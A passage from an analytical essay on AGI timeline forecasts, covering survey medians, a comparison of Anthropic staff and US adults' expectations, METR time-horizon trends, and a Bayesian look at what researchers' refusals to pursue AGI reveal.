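Headlines tend to drop the words "if it happens". An 80 percent chance of AGI this century and an even chance that it would come by 2050 multiply to only a 40 percent chance by 2050. The experts' 75 percent date is 2065, so their overall even-odds year is somewhere around 2057. (This treats the medians as one person's opinion, which is a simplification.)

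Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel also came to expect AI to have more impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the superforecasters raised their forecasts by 0.39 points and the experts, who had started higher, raised theirs by 0.20. But 74 percent of panelists ended within a point of their first answer.

### What people inside a company see

Anthropic's employees are an extreme case of a group that chose to work on very capable AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the employees' expectations with those of US adults. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August.

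| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

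The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only adults who use AI at work. Anthropic calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and they linked automation of their own jobs to higher unemployment in much the same way. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the economy.

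That is plausible, since the employees work with the company's models all day. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees who own shares have a reason to hope for it. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later. If the employees already gave the high numbers on their first day, selection would explain most of the gap.

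There is better evidence that inside information matters. Outsiders changed their forecasts after METR's November report on Anthropic made some of the company's internal evidence public. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster, so he now expects full automation of AI research sooner. His view of what would follow changed less. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold everything back, but that the shortage could still appear later.

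Davidson changed his view because he read a report, not because he joined a company or became more optimistic by temperament. A professor who expects AGI late may therefore be reasoning well from less evidence. Insiders are uncertain too. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

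### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most cited measurements in these arguments. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50 percent.

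GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do anything a person can do in two hours, nor does it mean that the model works alone for that long. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an employee who knew the project would usually be faster.

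In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 6.2 doublings beyond 27 hours. At that pace a model would reach it around October 2028. If the doubling time returned to about seven months, close to the longer-run trend, a model would reach it in mid-2030.

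The exact horizons are uncertain, but their growth rate is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large amounts to only about four months of progress.

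It matters much more whether the trend applies to work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 “borderline above the bar” at designing tests, and models from a year earlier “clearly below the bar”.

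The strongest argument that specialty affects forecasts is probably that researchers see different amounts of progress in their own work. A programmer has watched AI go from finishing a line of code to finishing several days' work, while a researcher who mostly chooses between vague ideas, or who builds robots, has seen much less change. Both can describe what they see honestly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

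### Short forecasts that someone can check

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but it is possible to check some shorter-term ones. In the 2022 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In the 2023 round they expected this in 2025, although AI could arguably already do it in 2023.

Progress overtook the Forecasting Research Institute's panel even faster. The panel predicted the length of the longest tasks that a model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. METR says the 80 percent trend is very similar to the 50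 percent one, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 3.1 to 8 hours would take about five months.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are a useful warning against overcorrecting. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon of any model at the end of the year would be 24 hours, her median in a range of about 15 to 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about 5 for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours. It is only loosely comparable because it comes from a different set of tasks, but her January forecast looks better than her revised one. The February estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was a reason to make a smaller revision.

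Cotra also doubts that the measure will mean much for very long tasks. Most year-long software projects consist of many shorter tasks that a team can divide up. A model that can reliably work for two weeks might then manage a project of any length, or it might fail because nothing keeps track of the whole plan. I don't think anyone can tell which from METR's chart.

A list of the milestones AI has already met makes forecasts look too late, because it leaves out milestones that were expected by now but not reached. A fair count would include every forecast whose date has passed, and some of those were too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI that had already failed by 2012, and Richard Loosemore's even-odds date of 2020 has passed too.

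### How much a refusal tells

Someone who knows all this might still treat a researcher's refusal to work on AGI as a sign that AGI is far off. It is a sign, but a weak one. Suppose that 90 percent of researchers would decline AGI work if AGI were far off, and 70 percent would decline it if AGI were near. You start with no idea which is true, so you give each a 50 percent chance, and then learn that one randomly chosen researcher has declined. The chance that AGI is far off becomes

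0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.5625

or about 56 percent. Refusal is common in both cases, so it hardly distinguishes them. A researcher who joins an AGI project tells you more. Only 10 percent would join if AGI were far off and 30 percent if it were near, so the chance that AGI is far off falls to 25 percent.

If ten researchers chosen at random all refused to pursue AGI, and had decided independently, the probability would rise to about 93 percent. In practice, researchers read the same papers and had the same teachers, so their decisions are probably not independent. A list of ten famous researchers who refuse is almost no evidence, because anyone could compile one from a field of many thousands whether AGI was near or far. Forecasters would need to know what share of researchers refuse.

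The reason for a refusal can matter more than the refusal. The table divides the same 90 and 70 percent among invented reasons:

| What the researcher does | If AGI is far | If AGI is near | Chance that AGI is far, after learning this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines because AGI is too distant | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Declines because it is a bad target | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Declines because it is dangerous | 5% | 25% | 17% |
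| Declines for personal reasons | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Joins an AGI project | 10% | 30% | 25% |

On these numbers, a researcher who refuses to work on AGI out of fear is stronger evidence that it is near than one who joins. The 50 percent for "too distant" is generous because it assumes that researchers can tell how near AGI is. Hinton and Bengio both thought it was distant until 2023. If 40 percent of researchers would give that reason even with AGI near, hearing it would raise the chance that AGI is distant only from 50 to 56 percent.

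### Forecasts and money

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can affect when it arrives. Suppose AGI needs $10 trillion of research in total, and investors spread that sum over the time they expect it to take. If they expect it to take ten years, they spend $1 trillion a year and get it in ten years. If they expect it to take forty, they spend $250 billion a year and get it in forty. Either forecast would come true, and the investors wouldn't find out that the other date was possible.

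British funders cut AI research after the Lighthill report, and the slower progress that followed made the report's pessimism look wiser than it may have been. Most of the money now goes to optimists. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and that enthusiasts cite METR's chart as evidence that AGI is close. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do.

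Optimistic forecasts can attract investment without bringing AGI sooner. If AGI needs $40 trillion, investors who expected it to cost $10 trillion will have spent their whole budget after ten years and have no AGI. They may then stop funding it, as sponsors did in the AI winter of the late 1980s, in which case the optimistic forecast will have delayed AGI. Money also helps less if AGI requires an idea that nobody knows how to look for.

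Forecasters have a reason to skew their dates. A company raising money benefits from predicting a short timeline, while a professor seeking funding for an alternative to language models benefits from predicting a long one. Both may be sincere, since people easily believe what benefits them financially. Brooks partly corrects for this by scoring his own dated predictions, as does Cotra, who is near the opposite end of the debate.

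A prediction that AGI is near can also delay it. Amodei wants a waiting period written into law because he expects very powerful AI soon. If Congress passed one and AGI came later than he predicted, his critics would probably say he was wrong about the date, even if the waiting period had caused the delay.
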